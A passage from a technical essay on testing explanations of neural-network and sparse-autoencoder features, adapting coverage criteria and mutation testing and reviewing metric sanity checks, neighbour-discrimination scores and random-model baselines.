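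The newest evidence on software is less encouraging. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had language models write both programs and tests, and collected 6,066 faulty programs. They counted a fault as triggered if at least one test made the faulty program give a different output from a correct one. Test suites with the highest statement coverage attainable from the generated tests triggered 32.9% of the faults on average, and those with the highest attainable branch coverage triggered 38.9%. These rates are low partly because the study kept only the hardest fault per task for each model and left out any that a quarter or more of the tests would trigger.

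The suites detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults. The tests often ran the faulty code on an input that could reveal the fault, but they passed anyway because the language models had written the wrong expected output. Coverage of an explanation's cases has the same weakness. "October is the wettest month" counts as covering its case even if the judge wrongly decides that it doesn't fit "names of months".

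### Neuron coverage and its critics

*DeepXplore* (2017) carried coverage over to neural networks. Code coverage tells a tester little about a network, because almost the same code runs on every input. The paper therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test. If $N$ is the set of neurons and $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$,

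$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}.$$

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as a variant of statement coverage. The idea appeared while the field was growing quickly. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) found that 85% of the papers published on testing machine learning systems since 2007 had appeared from 2016 onwards. Researchers soon proposed refinements, including the bands described above and a measure that counts outputs outside the range seen in training.

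Criticism soon followed. *DeepXplore* had reported that 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that high coverage was hard to reach. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100% of neurons, and adds that failures remain to be found after that point. The results can differ this much because coverage depends on the network and on the threshold for counting a neuron as covered. Yuan and colleagues found that most existing measures were highly sensitive to such settings and that there was little guidance on how to choose them.

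Kim and colleagues cite work by Harel-Canada and others showing that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and can even coincide with finding fewer faults. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) cites three studies that found no significant correlation between neuron or layer coverage and the number of errors a test set reveals.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues had more success with other measures, including input distribution coverage. These were strongly related to fault detection, but the relationship was usually highly nonlinear and differed between networks, so 80% coverage could mean good fault detection in one network and poor detection in another. They therefore calibrate the measure for each network, using samples of its training data to learn what rate of fault detection goes with each level of coverage. A researcher could try something similar with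 explanations, by checking how often suites at a given level of coverage expose explanations already known to be wrong.

Yuan and colleagues attributed the problem to comparing neurons with program statements. A statement either runs or doesn't, but a neuron below the threshold can still influence the output, and neurons in a layer tend to vary together. They proposed a measure without thresholds, which for a single neuron is the variance of its outputs. Kim and colleagues replied that this is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the suite is no weaker.

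Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent this by ignoring any test that would lower the score. Kim and colleagues showed that the score then depends on the order of the tests. In their experiments, shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%. Counting listed cases avoids both problems, which is a good reason to use bands for activation strength, even though their boundaries are arbitrary.

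Only some of these objections apply to explanations. Activation coverage concerns one feature at a time, so correlations between neurons matter little. The choice of thresholds and the risk of unnatural inputs matter as much as before. If a language model keeps rewriting a text until the feature's activation reaches an empty top band, the result may be a string of dates that nobody would write.

Researchers were still using and revising these measures in 2026. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) re-examines them for language models and excludes one because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of neurons. *Less is Enough* (2026) replaces neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder and measures the share of task-relevant features that a dataset activates. It proves that this measure is exact, but only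 in the sense that the autoencoder's features define what counts as covered. The measure shows whether a dataset activates many features, whereas testing an explanation requires varied texts for one feature.

### Reading a coverage figure

A coverage report is most dependable when it shows that a case has no tests. If the suite has no example of a month in French prose, nobody has tested the explanation there, whatever the results elsewhere. A single percentage hides such gaps. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer of a network separately instead of adding the layers up, and the same advice suits explanations. A report might list coverage as all 40 possible texts from the pairwise table, nine of ten activation bands and three of six kinds of source, and then name the missing cases.

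A full list supports much less. It shows that the suite has at least one text for each case somebody thought of, but one text may not represent its case, and the list may leave out the case that matters. The share of cases in which an explanation fails is also not an error rate, because the list gives every case the same weight. "Names of months" fails on all twelve prose texts in the pairwise table, which is 30% of the 40 possible texts, even if the judge rejects every personal name. In the invented set, the explanation is too broad for only 0.2% of all texts. Estimating an error rate also requires knowing how common each case is.

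Coverage also ignores how well a text distinguishes between explanations. It gives full credit for "14 June 1998", which fits both "names of months" and "names of months inside dates". Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that mutation scores, which count how many deliberately altered versions a test suite rejects, may measure a suite's quality better than coverage does.

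## Mutation scores and the rejection of near alternatives

In mutation testing, a tester makes many slightly altered copies of a program and checks whether the tests distinguish them from the original. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces the idea to a 1971 student paper. Unlike coverage, mutation testing does not count running a piece of code if the tests would still pass with that code broken.

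### Mutants of a program

The altered copies are called mutants, and a rule for making them, such as replacing one comparison with another, is called a mutation operator. The February function returns 29 if the year is divisible by 4 and 28 otherwise. The table shows the results of running four of its mutants on the two years that were enough for full branch coverage.

| Change | 2023 (original: 28) | 2024 (original: 29) | Result |
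|---|---|---|---|
| 30 instead of 29 | 28 | 30 | Rejected |
| `!=` instead of `==` | 29 | 28 | Rejected |
| `year % 2` instead of `year % 4` | 28 | 29 | Survives |
| `<=` instead of `==` | 28 | 29 | Equivalent |

A set of tests rejects a mutant (software testers usually say "kills") if the mutant's answer differs from the original's on at least one test. The mutant that divides by 2 survives because it gives the right answer for both years. Adding 2022 to the tests rejects it. No year can reject the mutant with `<=`, since the remainder is never negative. It is an equivalent mutant, with different code but the same behaviour.

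If $M$ is the set of mutants and $Q$ the equivalent ones among them, the mutation score of a suite $T$ is

$$\mathrm{MS}(T) = \frac{|\{m \in M \setminus Q : T \text{ rejects } m\}|}{|M \setminus Q|}.$$

The two test years give a mutation score of 2/3, and adding 2022 raises it to 1. The function still gives the wrong answer for 1900, but the score doesn't reflect this because none of these small changes involves century years.

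*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, points out that mutation can also imitate coverage. If a tester makes one mutant for each statement by deleting that statement, a suite must run every statement to reject all the mutants. Running every statement is not enough to reject them all, however, because a test can run a statement that does not affect its result.

### Mutants of an explanation

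Mutating an explanation is an adaptation of this method. The operators have to work on meaning, because a small change to the wording can be a huge change to the claim. Deleting one letter turns "names of months" into "names of moths". Some natural operators are:

| Operator | Explanation | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | "names of months" | "names of summer months" |
| Broaden | "names of months" | "words for times of the year" |
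| Add a condition | "names of months" | "month names in dates" |
| Drop a condition | "month names in dates" | "names of months" |
| Swap for a surface cue | "step-by-step reasoning" | "words like 'wait' and 'therefore'" |
| Replace outright | "names of months" | "names of rivers" |

A suite rejects a mutant of an explanation if the mutant fails, which under the strict pass rule takes one text on which the judge's answer disagrees with the feature. Software testers compare the mutant with the original program instead. The two definitions agree as long as the original passes every test, but they come apart when it fails. (A researcher can also keep the explanation and alter the feature, which answers a different question.)

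### Six mutants of "names of months"

Suppose the suite has five top-activating texts and five random ones. The top five are English dates that include a month, two of them in summer, and the random texts mention no months, weekdays or seasons. The table shows how many mistakes each explanation makes on these ten, and whether four further texts fit it.

| Explanation | Mistakes on the ten texts | "June Carter" | "Tuesday the 14th" | "in summer" | "14 juin" |
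|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "names of months" (original) | 0 | yes | no | no | yes |
| "names of summer months" | 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| "names of rivers" | 5 | no | no | no | no |
| "month names in dates" | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| "months and weekdays" | 0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "words for times of the year" | 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "English month names" | 0 | yes | no | no | no |
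| Does the feature activate? | | no | yes | no | yes |

The ten texts reject only "names of summer months" and "names of rivers", so their mutation score is 2/6. The paraphrase "what the twelve parts of the year are called" would be another mutant, but it doesn't count because it is equivalent to the original. Including it would lower the score to 2/7.

Adding the four further texts rejects all six mutants. It also rejects the original, which is wrong about "June Carter" and "Tuesday the 14th". The mutant "months and weekdays" would survive if a strict judge rejected "June Carter", so the researcher should then replace that text with "June is the wettest month".

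Each of the four texts separates one surviving mutant from the original explanation, and the original is right on two of them. The feature does not activate on "in summer", which rules out the mutant "words for times of the year", and it does activate on "14 juin", which rules out "English month names". These two mutants had survived only because the tests were weak. On "June Carter", the mutant "month names in dates" is right and the original is wrong, and the same is true of "months and weekdays" on "Tuesday the 14th". Each of these mutants contains half of the correct explanation, "names of months and weekdays in dates". In the invented set of 100,000 texts, "month names in dates" makes 100 mistakes and the original makes 300.

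A surviving mutant can therefore mean that the tests are weak or that the mutant is a better explanation than the original. Testers can find out which by writing a text on which the two explanations make different predictions and measuring the feature on it.

Similarly, a test written to reject a mutant of a program can expose a fault in the program itself. *Fault-Based Testing* uses a small program that converts line endings between operating systems, which one of the authors used regularly and believed to be correct. Seven tests rejected one of its four mutants, for a score of 25%, or 33% after leaving out a mutant equivalent to the original. To reject the other two, the authors added a file that mixed two kinds of line ending. This rejected only one of them, because the other mutant and the original program gave the same wrong output.

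Jia and Harman say the usual procedure in this situation is to fix the program before running any mutants. For the months feature, this means changing the explanation to "names of months and weekdays in dates" and making new mutants. The 14 texts reject "names of months and weekdays", "month names in dates" and "English names of months and weekdays in dates". But "dates of any kind" and "names of months, weekdays and holidays in dates" survive, so the score is 3/5. The next texts to try are "14.06.1998" and "Easter 1998". A mutation score depends on both the suite and the explanation, since the same 14 texts scored 6/6 for the earlier explanation.

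The score also depends heavily on which mutants count. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports that the same software tests score 26.09% when mutants in code that no test runs are included, and 41.38% when they are excluded. For explanations, excluding untested cases would be badly misleading. All four mutants that survive the first ten texts differ from the original explanation only on kinds of text that the suite lacks, so excluding them would raise the score from 2/6 to 2/2. Easy mutants also inflate the score. Adding ten unrelated explanations, such as "names of fruit", would raise it from 2/6 to 12/16.

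*Fault-Based Testing* calls a mutant useful only if it differs from the original on at most a small share of the tests. It warns that a partial score is meaningful only if the mutants occur in the same proportions as real faults, which is implausible. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the suite would catch 80% of real errors, so the chapter recommends aiming to reject every mutant in the sample.

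### Tampering with labels

Even if the right texts are in the suite, the score that summarises the results may not change when the explanation is mutated. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring metrics for this problem, covering the methods of 19 earlier studies. They altered the list of inputs that fit an explanation and checked whether the score fell. These tests fit the definition of mutation well, though the paper doesn't use that term.

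The missing-labels test removes half of the "fits" labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of "fits" labels by adding them to random other inputs, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues scale each metric to run from 0 to 1 and count a change as detected if the score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if it detects more than 90% of changes in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

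Neither recall nor precision alone singles out the right explanation for the neuron that fires on pets. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. It is 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 only for "pet".

Five metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The table gives average results on real neurons for these five and for four that failed.

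| Metric | Missing labels noticed | Extra labels noticed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

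Recall and precision fail however often the neuron fires, because each ignores one kind of error. Most of the other failures come from rarity. Suppose a neuron fires on a share $\gamma$ of inputs and an explanation fits exactly those. Doubling the labels adds a share $\gamma$ of wrong ones, all among the silent inputs, which make up $1-\gamma$ of the total. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on activating and silent inputs, so it falls by

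$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

This loss is 0.056 if the neuron fires on one input in ten, but only 0.0005 if it fires on one in a thousand. For the months feature, which fires on 0.4% of texts, an explanation that fits twice as many texts as it should would lose just 0.002. By contrast, the F1 score would fall by a third regardless of $\gamma$, because precision drops from 1 to 0.5 while recall stays at 1.

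This is a serious problem for interpretability because detection is usually summarised by balanced accuracy and most autoencoder features are rare. Even a better metric can fail if the sample is biased. Correlation passes on random samples, but Oikarinen and colleagues also tested it on samples of 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones, much as Bills and colleagues do. On these samples, it detected extra labels in only 2.7% of cases for simulated neurons that fire on one input in a thousand. Oversampling activating inputs is acceptable if the calculation corrects for it.

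Because random labels may not resemble real mistakes, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on image classes with real categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same metrics passed, and the researchers call the results essentially identical. However, balanced accuracy detected 64.5% of the real broader categories and none of the random ones, possibly because a real category often contains more than two classes, which adds more labels than doubling does.

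Passing both tests does not make a metric reliable. Cosine similarity passes, but it performs very poorly when a constant is added to every activation, while correlation is unaffected. The tests also use correct labels, whereas a language-model judge makes mistakes. In the earlier example, where the feature was active on 1 passage in 1,000 and the judge wrongly accepted 1% of the rest, a perfect explanation has an F1 score of 0.167 instead of 1, and one that fits twice as many passages scores 0.154. The difference between the two explanations is about 0.01, compared with a third when the labels are correct, so a metric that passes the tests still needs an accurate judge.

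### Equivalent mutants and unreliable judges

No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs behave identically is undecidable in general. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of generated mutants are equivalent. Someone has to inspect the surviving mutants by hand, and wrongly labelling one as equivalent or as non-equivalent changes the score.

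Paraphrases of an explanation are usually easy to recognise, but it is harder to decide how to treat a mutant that differs from the original only on very rare texts. Unlike "names of months", the mutant "names of months, including those of the French Revolutionary calendar" clearly fits "9 Thermidor", but a corpus of modern news might never mention that month. The two explanations differ in meaning but are equivalent for any purpose that involves only such news. The researcher should therefore state the population of texts before leaving out any mutants.

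*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* uses a language model to write mutants and shows it the existing tests, because without them it may write redundant, equivalent or trivially detectable mutants. The same method would work well for explanations. A researcher could give a model the ten texts and their activations, and ask for explanations that agree with all ten but differ in meaning from "names of months". Each answer would be a surviving mutant by design and would suggest a new text to test.

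An unreliable judge can make a mutant look rejected when it isn't. If a judge errs at random on 2% of texts, a correct explanation has an 87% chance of failing at least one of 100 texts. Researchers who mutate neural networks have a similar problem, because retraining the same network gives slightly different results. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition of rejection from earlier work. Researchers train 20 copies each of the original and the mutant, and count the mutant as rejected only if the difference in performance is statistically significant and not negligible.

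For explanations, the counterpart is to ask the judge several times, or to ask several judges, and reject a mutant only if the disagreement with the feature persists. Equivalent mutants also help check the judge, as the paraphrases do in the metamorphic tests.

### Nearly right explanations and combined errors

Mutants are small changes, but real errors may be large. Jia and Harman describe two hypotheses, both proposed in 1978, that justify using small changes anyway. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs that are close to correct. The coupling effect is that tests which detect all simple errors also detect more complex ones.

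The language model that writes an explanation is the counterpart of the competent programmer, but its explanations are often not close to correct. Of the 19 seriously faulty explanations that Parkhamchuk and Payne found, only seven had faults that narrowing or broadening could imitate. For example, no small edit would turn "names of months" into a claim about the model's next word. Few people would think of the right mutant for the GPT-2 XL neuron that fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

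The coupling effect has better support. Jia and Harman report an experiment by Offutt in which tests that rejected all mutants with one change also rejected over 99% of those with two or three, though the programs were small. They also mention a formal proof for errors in Boolean logic.

The effect also holds for some explanations. Let $E$ be the set of texts that fit an explanation, and suppose that the explanation passes the suite. Adding an alternative $W$, such as weekdays, gives the mutant $E \cup W$. If the suite rejects this mutant, some text in the suite must be in $W$ but not in $E$ and must not activate the feature. That text also fits any more complicated mutant $F \cup W$, so the suite rejects that mutant too.

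Similarly, adding a condition $C$, such as being in a date, gives $E \cap C$. If the suite rejects $E \cap C$, it includes an activating text that is in $E$ but not in $C$. That text is not in $F \cap C$ either, so the suite also rejects $F \cap C$. Therefore, if a suite rejects each addition on a list when it is made alone, it also rejects every mutant that combines additions from the list, because the last addition is enough to make the mutant fail.

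The argument assumes that the original passes and that the judge interprets "and" and "or" consistently. It also covers only the alternatives and conditions on the list. Unlisted errors are therefore a greater danger than combinations of listed ones, since a suite that rejects every combination of weekdays, seasons and languages may still miss a feature that responds only to dates at the top of a letter.

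Riccio and colleagues measured how well tests catch errors they were not designed to catch. They generated inputs to reject all but one of a set of neural-network mutants, then tried those inputs on the mutant they had left out. Test sets enlarged with these inputs rejected the omitted mutant 82% of the time on average. A researcher could do the same with an explanation by writing texts to reject five of its mutants and checking how often those texts reject a sixth.

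### Mutation scores and real faults

Software researchers have extensively studied whether a high mutation score helps to catch real errors. In *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, Andrews, Briand and colleagues (2006) found that mutants predicted the detection of real faults in one industrial program, but cautioned that this was likely to vary between environments.

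Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults in five Java programs using 230,000 mutants. For 73% of the faults, they found coupled mutants, meaning that tests which detect the mutants also detect the fault. Another 10% needed new or stronger mutation operators, and the method could not produce coupled mutants for the remaining 17%. Mutant detection correlated more closely with real fault detection than statement coverage did.

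Suite size complicates this correlation, as it does for coverage. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found that the correlation became weak once they held suite size fixed. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest mostly added noise to the score. But the suites with the highest scores still found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. The weak correlation is also less worrying because Chen, Gopinath and colleagues later objected to fixing suite size, as described for coverage.

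In the most recent study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) collected over 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. When the models saw correct code, mutation scores helped show which models wrote tests that would catch later bugs, even with suite size held fixed. Zhao and colleagues consider mutation testing inapplicable when the code might already contain the bug. Mutation testing requires a suite that the original program passes, which would exclude the tests that expose the bug.

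Explanations are usually in this second situation, since the researcher doesn't know whether the original is right. Comparing each mutant with the feature instead of with the original explanation avoids discarding any tests, but the software results then provide only indirect support. Even for neural networks, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) had to re-examine whether mutants resemble real faults. A similar study of explanations could start with automatic explanations that people have corrected, and check whether suites with higher mutation scores expose more of the original errors.

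The evidence is more encouraging about using individual surviving mutants to improve a test suite. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) studied almost 15 million mutants at Google, where a mutation score would take too much computation and be hard to act on. Google's system instead shows developers at most seven surviving mutants per file during code review. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In files where they saw only coverage results, the correlation was −0.24. The study was not a randomised experiment, but it also examined past high-priority faults and found that mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant that could have prevented them.

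The same approach suits explanations. A score of 2/6 does not tell a researcher what to do next, but learning that "month names in dates" survived immediately suggests testing a month outside a date. (Planted errors can also help to rate the person or program that searches for counterexamples.)

### Telling the mutants apart

Rejecting every mutant takes fewer texts than the months example used. After the first ten texts, "June Carter" and "Tuesday the 14th" are enough, because every surviving mutant is wrong about at least one of them. But these two texts don't show whether the feature responds to French dates or to the names of seasons. The explanations "English month names" and "words for times of the year" match the original on all 12 texts.

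Shin, Yoo and Bae (2017), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Diversity-aware Mutation Adequacy Criterion*, propose a stricter score for cases like this. Their distinguishing mutation score requires the tests to separate the mutants from each other as well as from the original. For each mutant $m$, let $d_T(m)$ be the list of tests in $T$ that reject it. The list for the original $o$ is empty. The score is the number of different lists divided by the number of programs:

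$$\mathrm{DS}(T) = \frac{|\{d_T(m) : m \in M \cup \{o\}\}|}{|M| + 1}.$$

In their example, one test rejects all four mutants, so the ordinary score is 1. The distinguishing score is only 2/5, because the test separates the original from the mutants but not the mutants from each other. Adding a second test that rejects two of the four raises it to 3/5, and a third that separates the mutants within each pair raises it to 1.

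For explanations, the judge's yes-or-no answers can replace these lists, since explanations with the same answers pass and fail the same tests. The original and the six mutants make seven explanations.

| Suite | Mutants rejected | Different patterns of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The first ten texts | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 |
| With "June Carter" and "Tuesday the 14th" | 6 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| With "in summer" and "14 juin" as well | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |

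A mutation score may be even more useful for explanations than for software, because a researcher whose explanation has failed needs to know which alternative to try next, while a programmer mainly wants to know whether the program is wrong. The score also does not depend on the original explanation passing its tests.

Shin and colleagues tested their criterion on 352 real software faults. Suites that distinguished all the mutants found 94.3% of the faults on average, compared with 87.7% for suites that only rejected them all. Part of this gain came from size. The distinguishing suites had 1.56 times as many tests, and enlarging the other suites to match raised their average to 90.2%. For 85% of the faults, the criterion made no statistically significant difference, often because ordinary mutation testing already found the fault every time.

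For explanations, the distinguishing score mainly adds work for the judge. With the ordinary score, the judge can stop considering a mutant after the first text that rejects it. The distinguishing score needs an answer for every explanation on every text, or 98 answers for seven explanations and 14 texts.

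## Whether an explanation fits one feature or many

Mutation testing changes the explanation and keeps the feature, but a researcher can also pair the same explanation with a different feature and check whether the tests detect the swap.

A detection test can accept the same explanation for two features that never fire on the same text. Suppose the months feature is joined by a second feature, which fires on exactly the 200 texts in the invented set that mention a month outside a date, and the two never fire together. When the silent texts are chosen at random, the explanation "names of months" has a balanced accuracy of about 0.87 on the months feature and 0.998 on the second one, so the test would accept it for either.

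The example separates two claims. The first is that the explanation describes the feature, meaning that the feature fires on all the texts that fit the explanation and on no others. The second is that the explanation identifies the feature, meaning that it fits no other feature equally well. If the explanation is exact, the second claim nearly follows from the first, because another feature could fit equally well only by firing on the same texts, and testing on more texts could not distinguish the two. But researchers accept explanations that are only roughly right, so identification becomes a separate question.

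### One label on 101 features

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures how often features share an explanation. It examines 722 features that human experts had labelled for an earlier project. The features come from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a small research model. The experts used only 235 distinct labels. They gave 82.1% of the features the same label as at least one other feature, and they labelled 101 features "plural nouns".

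That makes 3.07 features per label on average, but this figure understates the crowding, because most features belong to large groups. The group sizes that McCann lists imply that the average feature is in a group of more than 20. McCann also expresses the ambiguity in bits. If $n_a$ of the $N$ features have label $a$, the uncertainty that remains after reading the label is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a.$$

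Here the uncertainty is 2.85 bits, out of the 9.50 needed to pick one feature from 722. An uncertainty of 2.85 bits is equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

Some of this sharing is harmless. An explanation describes which inputs activate a feature. It doesn't need to locate the feature, because a layer and an index number already identify it uniquely. Features in different layers may rightly have the same label, for instance because a later layer passes on what an earlier one computed. McCann concedes that some redundancy may be benign, and 60 of the 106 repeated labels span several layers. The data also pool two models, and it isn't a problem if both have a feature for plural nouns. The 722 features are also not a random sample. The fifteen most common labels all concern singular and plural forms or the words "he" and "she", so the 82.1% can't be generalized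 to a whole dictionary (the full set of an autoencoder's features).

But differences between layers and models don't explain every repeated label. The "plural nouns" features occupy 18 places, counting each component of each layer separately, so at least one place has six or more of them. All ten features labeled "she" are in a single place. McCann also counts only identical wording, so "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels.

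Some shared labels seem to be too broad, because the experts qualify several of the "plural nouns" features with notes such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts". If a feature fires only on plural nouns in algebra, a plural noun in a recipe is a counterexample showing that the label is too broad. Testing with good near misses would reveal this without looking at any other feature.

### Testing against neighbouring features

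McCann proposes a discrimination score for this problem. For a feature $f$ with explanation $E$, the researcher picks a set $\mathcal{D}(f)$ of $k$ similar features. For each neighbour $g$ in the set, she draws a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$, and a text $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$. If $J(t, E)$ is the judge's estimate of how probable it is that the feature fires on $t$, the score is

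$$S_{\text{disc}}(f, E) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{D}(f)} \Pr\big[J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\big].$$

McCann never ran this score with a judge, so there is no evidence yet of how it behaves on real features. The table uses the invented set to show what the score would measure, with the months feature as $f$ and the feature for months outside dates as its only neighbour. It assumes an accurate yes-or-no judge and counts a tie as half a win. McCann's formula gives no credit for a tie, although McCann expects about 0.5 for a label that fits both features. The table also assumes that 30,000 of the 100,000 texts contain a number, including every text with a date but no other text that mentions a month.

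| Explanation | Detection, random silent texts | Precision | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| "names of months" | 0.874 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| "names of months in dates" | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| "texts that contain a number" | 0.851 | 0.01 | 1.000 |
| "names of months and weekdays in dates" | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Adding "in dates" barely changes the detection score but raises discrimination from 0.375 to 0.875. Without those words, the explanation scores below chance because the judge ranks "June is the wettest month" above "Tuesday the 14th". The third row shows the danger of using discrimination alone. "Texts that contain a number" separates these two features perfectly, but 99% of the texts that fit it do not activate the months feature. The table supports McCann's intended use of discrimination as a supplement to detection.

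The amount of computation seems acceptable. McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs of texts each, and estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. But 32 pairs require only 64 judgements, while the detection test of Paulo and colleagues uses 200 texts per feature.

McCann's less demanding alternative, dividing the detection score by the number of features with the same label, is a bad rule. A true label with a score of 0.95 would fall to 0.009 if 101 features shared it, well below the 0.5 that a useless but unique label would get by chance. Labelling more layers would lower the score again, even though the feature and its explanation hadn't changed. Rewording the label or adding a serial number to it would restore the full 0.95. Reporting the number of features that share the label beside the score, counting only those in the same place,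 would be more informative.

The discrimination score also depends on which features count as similar. McCann uses Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate either. The two features in the table never fire together, so their similarity is zero, and McCann's rule would not select the neighbour that exposes the error.

The other common measure compares directions. Each feature adds its own column of the decoder matrix $D$ to the rebuilt internal state, and two features are similar if their columns point the same way. McCann mentions this as another way to choose neighbours, and guesses, but has not checked, that explanations would rank in much the same order with either measure. But Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the two measures can disagree completely. Two features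 can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion.

The first case matters here because large dictionaries often split a feature into several narrower ones. In the idealised model of splitting that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, the narrower features have the same direction but activate on different texts. This kind of splitting could produce one feature for months in dates and another for months elsewhere, and only comparing directions would pair them. It seems sensible to take some neighbours by each measure, and to add any feature in the same layer that already has the same label.

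Sometimes no wording could separate two neighbours, and a test that needs no explanation can help identify these cases. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) ask a person or a model to pick out an "intruder" from five texts. Four of the texts activate a feature, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. They took the test themselves on 105 features and found the intruder 64% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Their intruders come from any other feature. If a researcher drew them from one neighbour instead, a success rate near 20% would suggest that readers can't see any difference that an explanation could describe. A high rate would mean that readers can see a difference that the shared label leaves out.

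### Random dictionaries and random models

A more drastic swap replaces the whole dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some of their parts fixed at random values. They had GPT-4o mini explain 200 features from each autoencoder and tested every explanation on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. In their headline comparison, accuracy was 0.87 for a partly random dictionary and 0.90 for a fully trained one, based on a single training run of each. A version whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8) scored 0.88.

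Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such restricted directions have a probability below $10^{-315}$ of coming that close to any given true direction. They conclude that good scores don't guarantee that a dictionary is meaningful, and describe this as a criticism of current evaluation, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

For explanations of inputs, though, the decoder matters less than the encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature. In these versions, the encoder trained freely. An explanation such as "names of months" doesn't describe the decoder's direction, so it can be just as true when that direction is random. The version with a random encoder, in which training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder, is a closer test. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so randomizing the encoder did lower the scores. The gap of 0.02 or 0.03 in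 the other versions is also hard to interpret, because randomly chosen texts that don't activate a feature rarely reveal that its explanation is too broad. The trained features could have much more precise explanations without scoring much higher.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with random ones. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, the random weights had the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix. They then trained new autoencoders on the randomised models and gave 100 features from each autoencoder a fuzzing score. For the largest model, the curves summarising the judge's accuracy overlapped for the trained and random versions. The curves were further apart for small models.

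Heap and colleagues also included a control in which every occurrence of a word gets fresh random numbers as its input to the model. Its scores were near chance, which helps explain the result. The control removes a consistency that a random model otherwise has. Such a model represents the word "papers" in much the same way each time, so a feature can fire on that word, and an explanation that mentions "papers" is then correct.

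Features of an untrained model can score as high as those of a trained one, so a high score is poor evidence that the model learned the concept in training. In Mayo's terms, that claim has not passed a severe test. The explanations themselves may still be true.

Similar average scores don't show that the features are alike, either. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

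$$H_f = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest texts. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in random models it stayed lower. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and a high score. In the random versions, the features that fired on more varied tokens tended to score worse. So a random baseline is most informative when it compares like with like. An untrained model can easily have a feature for the word "June", but one that groups "14 June 1998" with "le 3 mars" and "Tuesday the 14th" would be much more surprising.

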